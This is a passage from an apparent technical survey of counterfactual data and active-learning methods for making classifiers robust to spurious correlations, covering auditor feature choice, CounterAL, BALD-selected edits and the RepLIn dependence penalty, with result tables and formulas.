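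Sen and colleagues also say that random choice probably did as well on the arrests data because there were few features. On Lending Club, a given feature would not have been varied in about a third of the runs, but the influences still converged. Correlated features probably helped, since redrawing one can fill the same empty regions as redrawing another.

A real auditor will often pick the wrong feature. The experiment suggests that poor choices slow the algorithm down but don't stop it from working, as long as every feature has some chance of selection. A developer with no trusted auditor could vary the features in turn, which covers all 19 in 19 rounds. This could work better than using an auditor who always overlooks the same feature.

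### What the guided choice knew

The guided choice relied on knowing how much each feature influences the labeller, which no real auditor would know. An auditor could estimate this by redrawing each feature 100 times, getting labels for the resulting inputs, and counting how often the label differs from the seed example's. The standard error would be at most five percentage points. For Lending Club this would take 1,900 labels, nearly half of the experiment's label budget, though the developer could also train on them.

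Even exact influences can mislead, because classifiers with equal influences can make different decisions. For example, a classifier might approve only applicants who are both old and well paid, while the labeller approves anyone who is either. The influences match, so there is nothing for the guided choice to correct, and the experiment's measure of influence error is zero. Redrawing either feature would reveal the disagreement.

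The stopping rule has a similar weakness. Influences may stop changing because the classifier has learned what it needed to, or because the latest labels contained nothing new. Adding more ordinary data barely changed the influences in the experiment, so a developer who bought only such data might stop while the influences are still wrong.

### What human auditors notice

Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested whether people can spot an unfair influence on a classifier's predictions. They showed 350 crowd workers profiles of loan applicants, with a prediction of whether each would repay on time. They had assigned each applicant a gender and made the training data biased against women. Some participants saw predictions from a classifier that used gender directly, while others saw predictions from one that instead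 used the applicant's university, which was sometimes a women's college. Some participants in each group also saw a chart of how much each feature contributed to the prediction.

The charts helped participants recognise bias that came through gender, but not bias that came through university. In both cases, participants who saw the charts approved fewer women. Participants got better at recognising the university bias once the researchers disclosed that the classifier favoured men and showed which universities were associated with women. These were lay people looking at ten applicants at a time, and a professional auditor might do better. Still, an auditor should see how strongly each feature correlates with protected attributes as well as how much influence it has, because a feature such as postcode may otherwise look harmless.

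Auditing an image classifier is harder because there is no list of named features to check. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some of the classifiers relied on a signal the researchers had planted in the pictures. Participants who weren't warned about the signal gave those classifiers a median rating of 4 with no explanation and 3 with any of three kinds of explanation. Participants who were warned clearly rejected them, with a median rating of 2, only when given the kind of explanation that measures reliance on a concept the user has named in advance.

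People judge a classifier better when they know the correct rule. Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, told 17 students that a small image counted as positive if its two top corners were white. The students then watched a classifier's predictions improve over five rounds. Without explanations, 35% believed that it had learned the rule. When highlighted pixels showed the classifier coming to rely on the top corners, 65% believed it had, compared with 12% when the highlights never settled there, although the predictions were identical. A lender could similarly write down the acceptable grounds for refusing credit, for its auditor to use as a standard, before anyone looks at the influences.

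Teso and Kersting's training method, CAIPI, gives the user more power than Sen and colleagues give the auditor. The user marks parts of an input that should not matter, and CAIPI varies those parts and keeps the label without asking a labeller. They tried it on pictures of clothing in which the shade of a small patch revealed the label in the training data but not in the test data. Accuracy rose from 48% to 82% with one altered copy of each training picture. The corrections came from a simulated user who was always right. A real user who marked a useful feature by mistake would add wrong labels to the training data. In Sen and colleagues' algorithm, the same mistake only wastes money, because the labeller can still say that the feature matters.

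Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso (2020), in *Toward Machine-Guided, Human-Initiated Explanatory Interactive Learning*, simulated users who make mistakes. Their user sees a summary of the classifier's predictions as ten clusters of similar points, picks a cluster where the classifier seems to go wrong, and supplies a labelled example from it. The chance of picking cluster i, which contains mᵢ mistakes, is

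P(i) = exp(θ · mᵢ) / Σ exp(θ · mⱼ)

where θ stands for the user's skill. Suppose one cluster contains ten mistakes and the other nine contain none. The user picks the faulty cluster almost every time if θ is 1, 23% of the time if θ is 0.1, and 10% of the time if θ is 0. The classifier improved considerably with θ at 1 and at 0.1, which fits the finding that auditors need not choose perfectly. But even the careless users always supplied a point that the classifier had got wrong, which takes knowledge a real user may lack. The study also used only one artificial dataset.

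The same study shows why the classifier's uncertainty is a poor substitute for an auditor. One class formed 25 clusters, and uncertainty sampling kept selecting points near the clusters it had already found. It missed many of the others because the classifier was confidently wrong about them. A classifier that has learned the age rule may be just as confident about young high earners.

### Letting a program choose

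UNMASK, the pipeline in which a language model proposes suspicious patterns in text, can automate part of the auditor's job. Ravuru and Srivastava compared it with simpler ways of choosing features for a classifier of toxic online comments, keeping the rest of the training procedure the same. The table gives BERT's accuracy on the worst of 16 groups of comments, one for each combination of label and mentioned demographic identity.

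| Source of the features | Accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 59.0% |
| Single words most associated with a label | 64.8% |
| A language model's proposals, unchecked | 65.1% |
| Single words that passed statistical tests | 68.2% |
| UNMASK | 71.8% |

The single words most associated with a label were all insults, while UNMASK's ten patterns covered six of the eight identities without demographic labels. But with a different training method, the single words did better than UNMASK, 69.3% to 66.0%, so the best features depend partly on how the developer uses them. Ravuru and Srivastava rebalanced real examples and collected no counterfactual labels, so their results are only indirect evidence about Sen and colleagues' algorithm.

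With images, the program that makes the edits can also choose which feature to vary. In Bender and colleagues' method, a generator alters a picture until the classifier changes its answer, without being told what to alter. When they substituted an older generator called ACE, accuracy still rose from 51% to 79% on smiling faces, where the misleading feature was a small copyright tag. Accuracy stayed at 51% on the brightness of a square, where the misleading feature was the whole background. Bender and colleagues note that some older generators tend to alter features that cover few pixels, which would explain the difference.

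### A labeller that is also a model

Sen and colleagues' experiment measures how well one model can imitate another, the labeller, which may be wrong. The full dataset also has regions with no examples, where the labeller's answers are as arbitrary as any other classifier's. Suppose the credit table were the full dataset and the labeller had learned the age rule from it. The algorithm would then train the second model to refuse young high earners, and the influence error would fall to zero, which would be a success by the experiment's measure.

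The imitation may also have been unusually easy. A logistic regression on 19 numbers has only 20 weights, and 4,000 consistent labels from another logistic regression are more than enough to estimate them accurately. Sen and colleagues do not say whether the labeller was always the same type of model as the learner, but if it was, the convergence is unsurprising. People's labels would be less consistent and might not fit any linear rule.

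A model also labels inputs that have no sensible label. Hooker and Mentch give the example of medical records that include sex and pregnancy. Redrawing pregnancy produces pregnant men as often as pregnant women, and a model will label all of these records, even though a doctor would refuse to label the pregnant men. Their second simulation showed that a random forest's labels in regions with no data can also depend on a feature that has no effect on the outcome. A classifier trained on those labels would learn to use the irrelevant feature too.

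*Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) makes the related point that human annotators can find arbitrary synthetic inputs awkward to label. *Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers* (2016) analyses labellers who make mistakes or decline to answer, but it covers active learning in general, not redrawn features.

### Labels that differ in difficulty

Sen and colleagues acknowledge that they assume every label costs the same and is equally certain, and that labelling inputs far from the data may require real experiments. They suggest accounting for the labeller's cost in future work. No published follow-up appears to have added such costs to their algorithm or tested it with a human auditor.

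In the credit table, half of the redrawn applications fall in the empty cells, so they would account for 2,000 of the experiment's 4,000 labels. If each of those labels required a test loan with an average loss of $500, as in the earlier example, the lender would lose $1 million. Fifty test loans in each empty cell would cost $50,000 in total and would probably be enough to tell the four rules apart, unless the repayment rate within a cell were close to 50%.

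Smaller changes would be easier to label. Borgonovo and colleagues describe a way to measure a feature's importance by moving it only to the ends of a short interval around its current value. Similarly, a lender could change an applicant's age from 34 to 36 instead of to 70, and an underwriter could label the result with some confidence. A single small change seldom reaches a region where equally accurate rules disagree. But later rounds can start from earlier counterfactual inputs, so the lender could extend the changes gradually and stop when the underwriter is no longer willing to give a label.

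## Choosing which examples to edit and label

After choosing a feature to vary, researchers must also choose which examples to vary it in. Sen and colleagues draw them at random, which works well when a program makes the changes. A person writing edits may manage only a few hundred texts out of thousands, so it helps to choose the ones the classifier would learn most from. Uncertainty sampling, the obvious acquisition rule to try, was designed for ordinary data and can fail when correlations shift.

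### Why uncertain examples may not help

In Joshi and He's linear model, training gives a robust feature r and a spurious feature s the same weight. The classifier predicts the label from the sign of the score (r + s)/3, so it is least certain when the score is near 0, for example when r = 1.5 and s = −1.5. The two features then point to opposite labels, so labelling that input shows which one to trust.

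Now suppose the classifier relies only on the spurious feature s. It confidently gives the same input the wrong label, and it is uncertain only about inputs with s near 0. Labelling one of these can show that r matters, but not that s is misleading.

*Active Learning of Robust Models* (Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the problem with a small simulation. The simulated data has two features that usually agree, which tilts the learned boundary away from the true one and leaves a large region where the classifier is confidently wrong. Uncertainty sampling picks no inputs from that region, and many of the inputs it does pick are ones the classifier already gets right.

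However, Chew and Wang (2026) report in *Cumulative Meta-Learning from Active Learning Queries for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that a 2022 study by Tamkin and colleagues found that uncertainty sampling does select examples on which the robust and spurious features disagree. The linear model allows both results, depending on how heavily the classifier already relies on the spurious feature.

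Chew and Wang address a different problem, which arises after the new examples are labelled. If 100 new examples join 9,900 old ones, they carry only 1% of the weight in the average error, and a large network can memorise them without changing its predictions on other inputs. Chew and Wang instead use each new batch to test how well training on the older data generalises, and adjust the training accordingly. This raised accuracy on the rarer groups of bird photographs by up to 29.9%.

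The pool may also lack the examples that matter, as in the credit example. Deng and colleagues trained RoBERTa on natural language inference and chose each new batch by entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. Accuracy on ordinary test pairs rose steadily over ten rounds, while out-of-domain accuracy stayed close to where it had started. Even labelling the whole pool of 1,666 pairs gave an out-of-domain accuracy of only 41.3%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. (One sentence in the paper's appendix says that this classifier was also trained on edits, but the table and the main description mention only the pool.)

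If the pool contains some of the missing combinations, knowing where the examples came from can help to find them. Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues average the classifier's uncertainty over each source, such as the country where a photograph was taken, and label examples from the sources with the highest averages. For example, bird photographs from Portugal and Spain may show similar species and backgrounds, while those from Iceland differ. Averaging reduces the effect of misleading confidence about individual pictures, and the method improved accuracy on the worst-performing group.

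### Editing the texts whose predictions fluctuate

Deng and colleagues add the missing examples by having people write them. In their method, CounterAL, an annotator labels a selected text and then edits it to fit each of the other labels. The selection rule has to judge a text before anyone has edited it, so it uses the history of the classifier's predictions:

v(x) = maxᵢ Varₛ( P(i | x, θₛ) )

Here θₛ is the classifier saved at checkpoint s during training, and P(i | x, θₛ) is the probability it gave to label i. The formula computes the variance of each label's probability across checkpoints and keeps the largest variance.

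Suppose four checkpoints estimate the probability that a review is positive as 0.9, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.1. The mean is 0.5 and the variance is 0.125. A second review gets 0.5 from all four checkpoints, so its variance is 0. CounterAL would choose the first review because its variance is higher, whereas entropy sampling would choose the second because the latest checkpoint's prediction for it is closer to 0.5.

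Each round then proceeds as follows:

1. Rank the unlabelled texts by v and keep the highest, four times as many as the batch size.
2. Group them into clusters of similar texts.
3. Take the text nearest the centre of each cluster, so that the batch is varied.
4. Have an annotator label each text and write the edits.
5. Train on all the originals and edits so far.

The first batch is random, because no checkpoints exist yet.

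Deng and colleagues reason that if a text's predicted label flips easily during training, a small edit should be enough to flip its true label. The original and the edit would then lie close together on opposite sides of the correct boundary, which shows the classifier where it is. Predictions can also fluctuate because a text is ambiguous, so an unstable prediction doesn't guarantee that a small edit will be enough. Still, close pairs seem to be useful. With 240 pairs for inference, training on close pairs gave an out-of-domain accuracy of 47.2%, compared with 41.0% for distant pairs. Distant pairs were slightly better on ordinary test data, at 80.2% against 78.6%.

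#### Results at equal numbers of examples

The main experiment compared CounterAL with five rules that select only ordinary texts. BERT-KM picks a varied batch by clustering, BADGE balances uncertainty and variety, and CAL selects texts whose predictions differ most from those of similar labelled texts. Of the other two rules, one selects at random and the other by entropy. Every method received the same number of examples, including CounterAL's edits. At the stated batch sizes, ten rounds come to 200 film reviews, 480 inference pairs or 960 pairs from a harder collection called adversarial inference. The out-of-domain test for film reviews used tweets, and each inference collection served as the out-of-domain test for the other.

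| Rule | Reviews: ordinary | Reviews: out of domain | Inference: ordinary | Inference: out of domain | Adversarial: ordinary | Adversarial: out of domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 92.2% | 82.8% | 76.3% | 36.7% | 39.9% | 33.1% |
| Entropy | 93.3% | 72.9% | 77.3% | 38.9% | 42.0% | 34.6% |
| BERT-KM | 91.8% | 76.7% | 76.6% | 37.5% | 38.5% | 33.1% |
| BADGE | 93.1% | 66.8% | 77.2% | 38.4% | 42.4% | 35.4% |
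| CAL | 92.9% | 72.4% | 77.6% | 37.7% | 39.3% | 34.9% |
| CounterAL | 91.9% | 86.2% | 78.9% | 45.0% | 52.4% | 51.3% |
| Whole pool | 93.9% | 81.9% | 82.9% | 41.3% | 56.5% | 37.1% |

CounterAL had the best out-of-domain accuracy in all three cases. On inference it led entropy sampling by about 3.5 standard errors, but its 45.0% accuracy is still poor for a task with three labels. On tweets it led random choice by only about 1.5 standard errors, which could be chance. The four more elaborate rules all did worse than random choice on tweets, by up to 16 points, perhaps because they picked reviews with unusually strong spurious correlations.

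Sets with the same number of examples can differ in cost. CounterAL's 480 inference examples consist of 160 originals and 320 edits. If an edit costs 2.4 times as much as a label, as in the earlier crowd-work calculation, the same money would buy 928 ordinary labels. But labelling all 1,666 pairs in the pool gave lower out-of-domain accuracy than CounterAL, so the difference in price does not change the result. The same holds for the other two collections.

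In these experiments, Deng and colleagues used collections whose texts already had human edits. They looked up the edits for the texts the rule selected, so no annotators took part.

#### What the edits and the selection each contribute

CounterAL combines edits, a selection rule and a training step that hides the features an original shares with its edit. Deng and colleagues also tested versions with one component removed or replaced. The table gives each version's out-of-domain accuracy.

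| Version | Inference | Adversarial inference |
|---|---|---|
| BADGE, no edits | 38.4% | 35.4% |
| CounterAL with BADGE's selection rule | 42.3% | 40.9% |
| CounterAL without clustering | 42.2% | 45.2% |
| CounterAL without special training | 43.8% | 48.4% |
| CounterAL | 45.0% | 51.3% |

On the inference task, adding edits and the special training to BADGE's selection raised accuracy by 4.0 points, and switching to CounterAL's selection rule added another 2.7. The 2.7-point gain disappears without clustering, so the variance formula did little on its own. On adversarial inference, the edits and training added 5.5 points, and the selection rule added another 10.4. Some of the 5.5-point gain may come from better label balance, because the pool's three labels occur in a ratio of 5:3:2, while writing an edit for each of the other two labels produces equal numbers of all three.

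A separate test on adversarial inference supports the variance formula. Deng and colleagues trained one classifier on 300 high-variance originals and their edits, and another on 300 low-variance originals and their edits. The first reached 50.6% out-of-domain accuracy and the second 34.6%, though the second had slightly better ordinary accuracy. However, the variances came from a classifier trained on the full labelled dataset, which a developer starting without labelled data would not have.

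A developer could also keep an existing selection rule and add edits separately, before or after selection. Editing the whole pool first lets the developer select from both originals and edits, but requires writing 3,332 edits for the inference pool. Editing only the selected texts takes much less work. The table gives out-of-domain accuracy on inference.

| Rule | No edits | Edits before selection | Edits after selection |
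|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 36.7% | 38.4% | 42.5% |
| Entropy | 38.9% | 41.6% | 41.0% |
| BADGE | 38.4% | 42.8% | 43.0% |
| CAL | 37.7% | 40.2% | 43.2% |

Editing randomly chosen pairs raised accuracy by 5.8 points, about 70% of the gap between random selection without edits and the full CounterAL system. That share is approximate because Deng and colleagues do not state whether these runs used the same total number of examples as CounterAL. Random selection did badly when examples were edited before selection, probably because it seldom picked an original together with its edits.

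The results were different for film reviews. Editing randomly chosen reviews after selection left accuracy on tweets almost unchanged, at 82.9%. Editing reviews chosen by BADGE raised it from 66.8% to 84.2%, but most of this gain made up for accuracy lost by using BADGE to select them.

The edits are useful here only if they change the label. When Deng and colleagues had people write label-preserving variants of the texts BADGE selected, out-of-domain accuracy on adversarial inference rose by only 0.6 points and ordinary accuracy fell by 7.5 points.

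### Generating edits where the labelling model is uncertain

When a program writes the edits, it can produce many candidates and select among them with a rule. Balashankar and colleagues try to select edits that their pairwise classifier has not yet learned to label. This classifier labels each edit by comparing it with its original.

They measure its uncertainty by running it several times on the same edit, each time with a different random part of the network switched off. This technique is called Monte Carlo dropout. The acquisition rule, known as BALD, gives each edit x′ the score

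score(x′) = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

where H is entropy, which is 1 bit for a 50–50 prediction and 0 for a certain one. Suppose one run gives an edit a 95% probability of being positive and another gives it 5%. The average prediction is 50%, with an entropy of 1 bit, while each separate prediction has an entropy of 0.29, so the score is 0.71. If both runs give 50%, the score is 1 − 1 = 0. The rule therefore favours edits on which confident versions of the model disagree, and passes over edits that every version finds ambiguous. (The printed formula averages the second term over original sentences instead of over runs, but the paper describes it as BALD and cites that method.)

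Balashankar and colleagues compared three versions of their system. One used Polyjuice's edits without active selection, another selected from the edits already generated, and the third had the generator write new edits in the uncertain regions. For each version, they trained the sentiment classifier on film-review sentences and tested it on six other collections. The table gives the error rates.

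| Test collection | No edits | No active selection | Selection from a pool | Fresh generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 9.2% | 7.2% | 9.2% | 7.2% |
| Yelp business reviews | 15.7% | 13.1% | 13.7% | 10.4% |
| Amazon clothing reviews | 20.0% | 17.2% | 15.9% | 12.9% |
| Tweets | 15.2% | 13.6% | 13.6% | 11.9% |
| IMDB, expert edits | 7.8% | 6.0% | 5.9% | 5.5% |
| IMDB, crowd edits | 13.5% | 10.3% | 10.1% | 9.9% |
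| Average | 13.6% | 11.2% | 11.4% | 9.6% |

Selecting from the pool made no difference on average, but generating new edits cut the error by about a seventh. Selection probably had no effect because the sentiment classifier always trained on 1,000 edits, roughly the size of the pool. Selection could then change which edits received human labels, but not which ones the classifier trained on.

Selection from the pool did help with unfamiliar edit types. In the test that withheld one edit type at a time from the labelling model, it cut the average error on that type from 3.8% to 2.4%, close to the 2.0% achieved with fresh generation. A developer who only needs better labels for existing edits could therefore skip fresh generation, which requires further training of the generator. A generator that keeps searching for uncertain cases may also drift towards ungrammatical or meaningless sentences,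 and Balashankar and colleagues say that catching these would require new filters.

### Counterfactuals for the first few dozen labels

Rules based on uncertainty work poorly at the start of a project, when the classifier has seen too few examples for its uncertainty to be reliable. *Leveraging Variation Theory in Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Optimized Active Learning* (Gebreegziabher, Ai and colleagues, 2025) applies variation theory to this stage. The theory comes from education research and holds that people learn a concept best from examples that differ in one respect while everything else stays the same.

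One program first looks for patterns shared by texts with the same label. If two restaurant reviews labelled "products" both praise the food, one pattern might be the word "food" followed later by an adjective. GPT-4o then rewrites each review to fit a different label while keeping the pattern. In one example, it turns a complaint about a $400 bill into a complaint about the service that still mentions the bill. A classifier that had learned to treat any mention of money as a sign of the label "price" would mislabel the new review.

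Three filters check the results. The first removes broken or incomplete sentences, the second confirms that the pattern is still present, and the third uses GPT-4o to check that the label has changed.

The experiments used business reviews with four labels, virtual assistant requests with 18 labels, and tweets labeled with one of six emotions. They used the datasets' existing labels in place of a human annotator. The table compares BERT classifiers trained with this method with the best of five alternatives at each point. Scores are macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives every label equal weight.

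| Labelled originals | Reviews: method | Reviews: best alternative | Requests: method | Requests: best alternative | Emotions: method | Emotions: best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| 30 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| 50 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| 70 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| 170 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

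With 10 or 30 labelled originals, the method was ahead on all three datasets, by wide margins on reviews and requests, but by 170 it was behind on all three. Gebreegziabher and colleagues suggest that later counterfactuals repeat patterns the classifier has already seen, and that it begins to overfit to generated text. They recommend going back to real data at that point.

The method's advantage faded less clearly when GPT-4o itself was the classifier, with the labelled examples in its prompt. The method fell behind on reviews with 70 examples but led on all three datasets with 120.

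The comparison counts only labelled originals, but the method's classifiers also trained on generated texts that most of the alternatives lacked. The comparison is fair if human labels are the main cost. The test data came from the same datasets as the training data, so the results show that the method's classifiers learn the ordinary task faster, but not whether they perform better when correlations shift.

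Filtering was essential. With 70 labelled reviews, BERT scored 0.23 when trained with unfiltered counterfactuals and 0.51 when all three filters were applied, compared with 0.35 for random selection without counterfactuals. Dropping only the third filter, the label check, reduced the score to 0.16. GPT-4o judged that 98% of the generated reviews had acquired the new label, but only 45% had lost the old one. Some were still about price, with a sentence about service added, so training on them as though they were only about service gives the classifier incorrect labels.

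### Choosing outcomes that could change a decision

A label that requires an experiment may be worth obtaining only if it could affect a particular decision. *Active Learning for Decision-Making from Imbalanced Observational Data* gives a rule for this case. The missing labels are the outcomes people would have had under a treatment or other action they did not receive.

The rule is based on the Type S error, which is the probability of being wrong about which action is better. When the model's uncertainty follows a bell curve, the estimated error for one patient is

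error = Φ(−|m| / d)

where m is the expected difference between the two outcomes, d is its standard deviation, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If m is 1 and d is 2, the error is Φ(−0.5), or 31%. If m is 4 and d is 2, it is 2%. The model is equally unsure about the size of the effect in both cases, but more information is much less likely to change the second decision.

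For each missing outcome, the algorithm calculates the average error for the target patient after retraining, weighting each possible answer by its predicted probability. It then requests the outcome with the lowest average error. If an answer halved d in the first case without changing m, the error would fall from 31% to 16%.

In tests on simulated patients and 747 records from a real infant-health trial with artificial outcomes, a variant that also does some exploring improved decisions faster than uncertainty sampling or a rule that seeks the most information about the whole population. On the infant-health records, a single answer produced a statistically significant improvement. Uncertainty sampling did poorly on the simulated patients because it asked about cases where the outcome itself was close to 50–50, even if they had little bearing on the target patient.

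The answers in both experiments came from a simulator. In practice they might come from a clinician who remembers the patient. The method also works with a judgement about which treatment would have worked better, without an estimate of the outcome. Its main drawback is the amount of computation, since it may require retraining the model for every candidate question.

### Whether people can label the chosen inputs

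The most informative inputs often lie near a boundary between labels, where people label least consistently. In *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries*, Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues (1997) describe an early attempt by Lang and Baum in 1992 that failed for this reason. Lang and Baum's algorithm was meant to learn to recognise handwritten digits by creating new images and asking people to label them. A typical image was a blur halfway between a 5 and a 7, and people's answers were too inconsistent to use.

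Angluin and colleagues responded with algorithms that accept "I don't know" as an answer and let the final classifier label those inputs either way. This is reasonable for a blurred image that shows neither digit, but less so for a young high earner, because the lender needs to know the applicant's chance of repaying even if the underwriter can't judge it.

Starting from a real input avoids many unrecognisable cases. *Textual Membership Queries* (2018) points out that nearly all arrangements of black and white pixels look like nothing, so a program that invents images of flowers from scratch will mostly produce noise. The paper creates new texts by modifying existing ones. Schumann and Rehbein (2019), in *Active Learning via Membership Query Synthesis for Semi-Supervised Sentence Classification*, had a neural network generate sentences for people to label. The resulting classifiers were competitive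 with those trained on selected real sentences, and annotation took substantially less time.

Large language models now write fluent edits, so annotators rarely have to label garbled text. In Gebreegziabher, Glassman and colleagues (2025), *Supporting Co-Adaptive Machine Teaching through Human Concept Learning and Cognitive Theories*, 18 people spent three 25-minute sessions labelling counterfactuals written by a language model. They labelled about 85 texts per session when the screen greyed out the unchanged words and about 70 when it did not. Adding the labelled counterfactuals to the training data improved the F1 score for 16 of the 18 people and raised the average from 0.52 to 0.72. The F1 scores compare each classifier with the labels of the person who trained it, so they do not depend on people agreeing with one another.

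A fluent example can still be hard to label. Agreement between participants (kappa) was 0.67 for business reviews and only 0.41 for emotions. The original's label also influenced some participants. One added the label "fearful" to a sad passage because the original had been fearful, and said that without seeing the original they would probably have labeled it only sad. Showing the original speeds up the work, but it can make people's labels more like ones copied from the original.

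CounterAL has a related problem, because it selects texts with fluctuating predictions, which can be hard for people to label too. In Deng and colleagues' study of tweets, the three volunteers' labels matched the official ones 82%, 88% and 85% of the time, and the researchers discarded the mismatches. At the average rate of 85%, a developer would need to label about 118 tweets to get 100 usable ones. BALD may suit human labellers better, since it gives a low score to edits for which every version of the model makes an uncertain prediction.

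### A guide to choosing a rule

The best rule depends mainly on how many labels the developer can obtain and on whether people or models write the edits. The thresholds below are rough and come from a few experiments on short English texts.

| Budget | Who writes the edits | Rule to start with |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 70 labels | A model | Keep the patterns behind each label, change the label, and filter strictly |
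| Up to about 70 labels | People | Pick a varied or random set of originals, and have the same person label and edit each one |
| A few hundred labels and edits | People | Pick originals with fluctuating predictions, one from each cluster |
| About 100 human labels and many automatic ones | A model | Generate fresh edits where the labelling model is uncertain |
| A few costly experiments | Nobody, since only the action changes | Request the outcome most likely to correct the decision |

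Random selection is a sensible fallback in the third row. On inference, it produced most of CounterAL's gain once people had edited the selected texts, and it requires no checkpoints or clustering. The full rule is easier to justify when the data are difficult, as with adversarial inference.

A developer using model-written edits should track accuracy on real examples as the labels accumulate, and stop adding edits if accuracy levels off but more ordinary data still improves it. If the classifier needs to stay accurate when correlations change, some of those real examples should come from another source, because CounterAL's advantage on film reviews did not show up on ordinary test data.

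However the training examples are chosen, part of the labelling budget should go to randomly chosen originals and edits that are kept out of training. Testing on examples chosen for their difficulty underestimates accuracy, and testing on examples chosen because they are easy to edit may overestimate it. With 200 random examples and a true accuracy of 80%, the estimate has a standard error of about three percentage points, which is small enough to detect a ten-point gain but not a two-point one.

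## Training on original and counterfactual inputs together

A developer with labelled counterfactual inputs can add them to the ordinary training data and train as before. If there are only a few, this may barely change the classifier, because they contribute little to the average error. The developer can instead sample them more often, add a penalty to the loss, or use information about which original each edit came from.

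### 400 examples among 40,000

*Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift* (Sreekumar and Boddeti, 2025) tested this with artificial data shaped like a windmill. Each point has two yes/no properties, A and B. A determines which blades the point can lie on, and B determines how far it lies from the centre. In the ordinary data B always equals A, so a classifier can predict A from either the blade or the distance. The blades are curved, which makes the distance much easier to learn.

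The intervention sets B by a coin toss and leaves A alone. The researchers generated new points instead of altering existing ones, but the effect is much like redrawing a feature, in that the distance no longer predicts A.

A network trained on 39,600 ordinary points and 400 intervened ones predicted A correctly for almost 100% of new ordinary points but only 58.6% of intervened ones. Always guessing the more common value of A would have scored 60%.

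They then sampled intervened and ordinary points equally often, so each intervened point counted 99 times as much as an ordinary one. Accuracy on intervened points rose to 68.7%, and accuracy on ordinary points fell to 93.2%. Even with equal sampling, the distance still gives the right answer for all of the ordinary points and half of the intervened ones, or 75% of the mixture.

Sreekumar and Boddeti describe such data with a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. Here, arrows run from A to B and from both A and B to the position of the point. Intervening on B deletes the arrow from A to B and keeps the rest. In their medical example, A is pneumonia and B is fluid around the lungs, and both show up on a chest X-ray. Pneumonia can cause the fluid, but so can other illnesses. A pneumonia classifier that relies on the fluid will make mistakes on patients whose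 fluid has another cause.

### What the mixing ratio does

A linear version of the problem shows how much the ratio matters. Suppose A is a number with variance 1, and B equals A in the ordinary data. The classifier receives two measurements, X₁ = A + noise and X₂ = B + noise, where the noise also has variance 1. It estimates A as v₁X₁ + v₂X₂. If a share β of the training data comes from an intervention that redraws B independently, least-squares regression gives the weights that solve

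2v₁ + (1 − β)v₂ = 1 and (1 − β)v₁ + 2v₂ = 1 − β

With β = 0, both weights are 1/3, as in Joshi and He's example with one robust and one spurious feature. The errors in the table are average squared differences from A.

| Share of intervened data (β) | Weight on X₁ | Weight on X₂ | Error on ordinary data | Error on intervened data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| 1% | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.77 |
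| 10% | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.69 |
| 50% | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Intervening on 1% of the data has almost no effect. An equal mixture removes most of the avoidable error on intervened data, but the weight on X₂ reaches zero only when all the data are intervened. Sreekumar and Boddeti prove this for their linear model in general. The last two columns show that the loss of accuracy on ordinary data is unavoidable here, because X₂ helps predict A in those data.

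Edits that reverse the label reduce the spurious feature's weight twice as fast. In Joshi and He's model, the spurious feature points to the wrong label in every edited example. If such edits make up a share p of the data, the same equations apply with 1 − 2p in place of 1 − β. The spurious feature's weight reaches zero at p = 1/2, which is the earlier case of one edit per original. Beyond that point the weight turns negative and the classifier starts to learn the opposite shortcut. At two edits per original, the weight is −0.09. With three possible labels, two edits per original is the right number, as long as each original gets one edit for each of the other labels.

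These calculations assume unlimited data. Sampling the same 400 points 99 times as often changes the ratio but adds no new examples, and a large network may memorise those points.

### Penalising dependence between representations

Sreekumar and Boddeti use the intervention in a second way. Their method, RepLIn, trains a network with separate representations, F for property A and G for property B. Each representation is a list of numbers from which a final layer predicts the property. A and B are independent after the intervention, so F and G should be independent too if F contains only information about A and G only information about B.

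To measure dependence, the method compares every pair of inputs in a batch. It records how similar the two inputs are according to F in a table K, and how similar they are according to G in a table L. If the pairs that look similar in one table also tend to look similar in the other, F and G are dependent. The measure is called HSIC, and its normalised form is

HSIC(F, G) = trace(K H L H) / (N − 1)²

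NHSIC(F, G) = HSIC(F, G) / √(HSIC(F, F) · HSIC(G, G))

where N is the number of inputs and H is a matrix that subtracts the averages from the tables. NHSIC is close to 0 for independent representations and 1 for identical ones. On intervened windmill points it was 0.79 after ordinary training and 0.54 after equal sampling. The researchers also trained many networks of different sizes. Those with a large loss of accuracy on intervened points always had strongly dependent representations, but some networks with strongly dependent representations lost little accuracy.

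RepLIn minimises the sum

L = L_pred + λ₁ · L_dep + λ₂ · L_self

L_pred is the usual prediction loss. L_dep is NHSIC(F, G), computed only on intervened inputs because A and B are related in ordinary data. A network could make L_dep small by filling F and G with irrelevant information, so L_self rewards each representation for depending on its own label. With two properties, L_self equals 1 − (NHSIC(F, A) + NHSIC(G, B))/4.

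#### How much intervened data the penalty needs

In the linear model, two useful solutions make the dependence penalty zero. The correct one predicts A from X₁ and B from X₂. The crossed one predicts A from X₂ and B from X₁. Sreekumar and Boddeti prove that the correct solution has the smaller training error if

β ≥ 1 − 1/|w| and β ≥ min( a/(2b + a), u/(w²a) )

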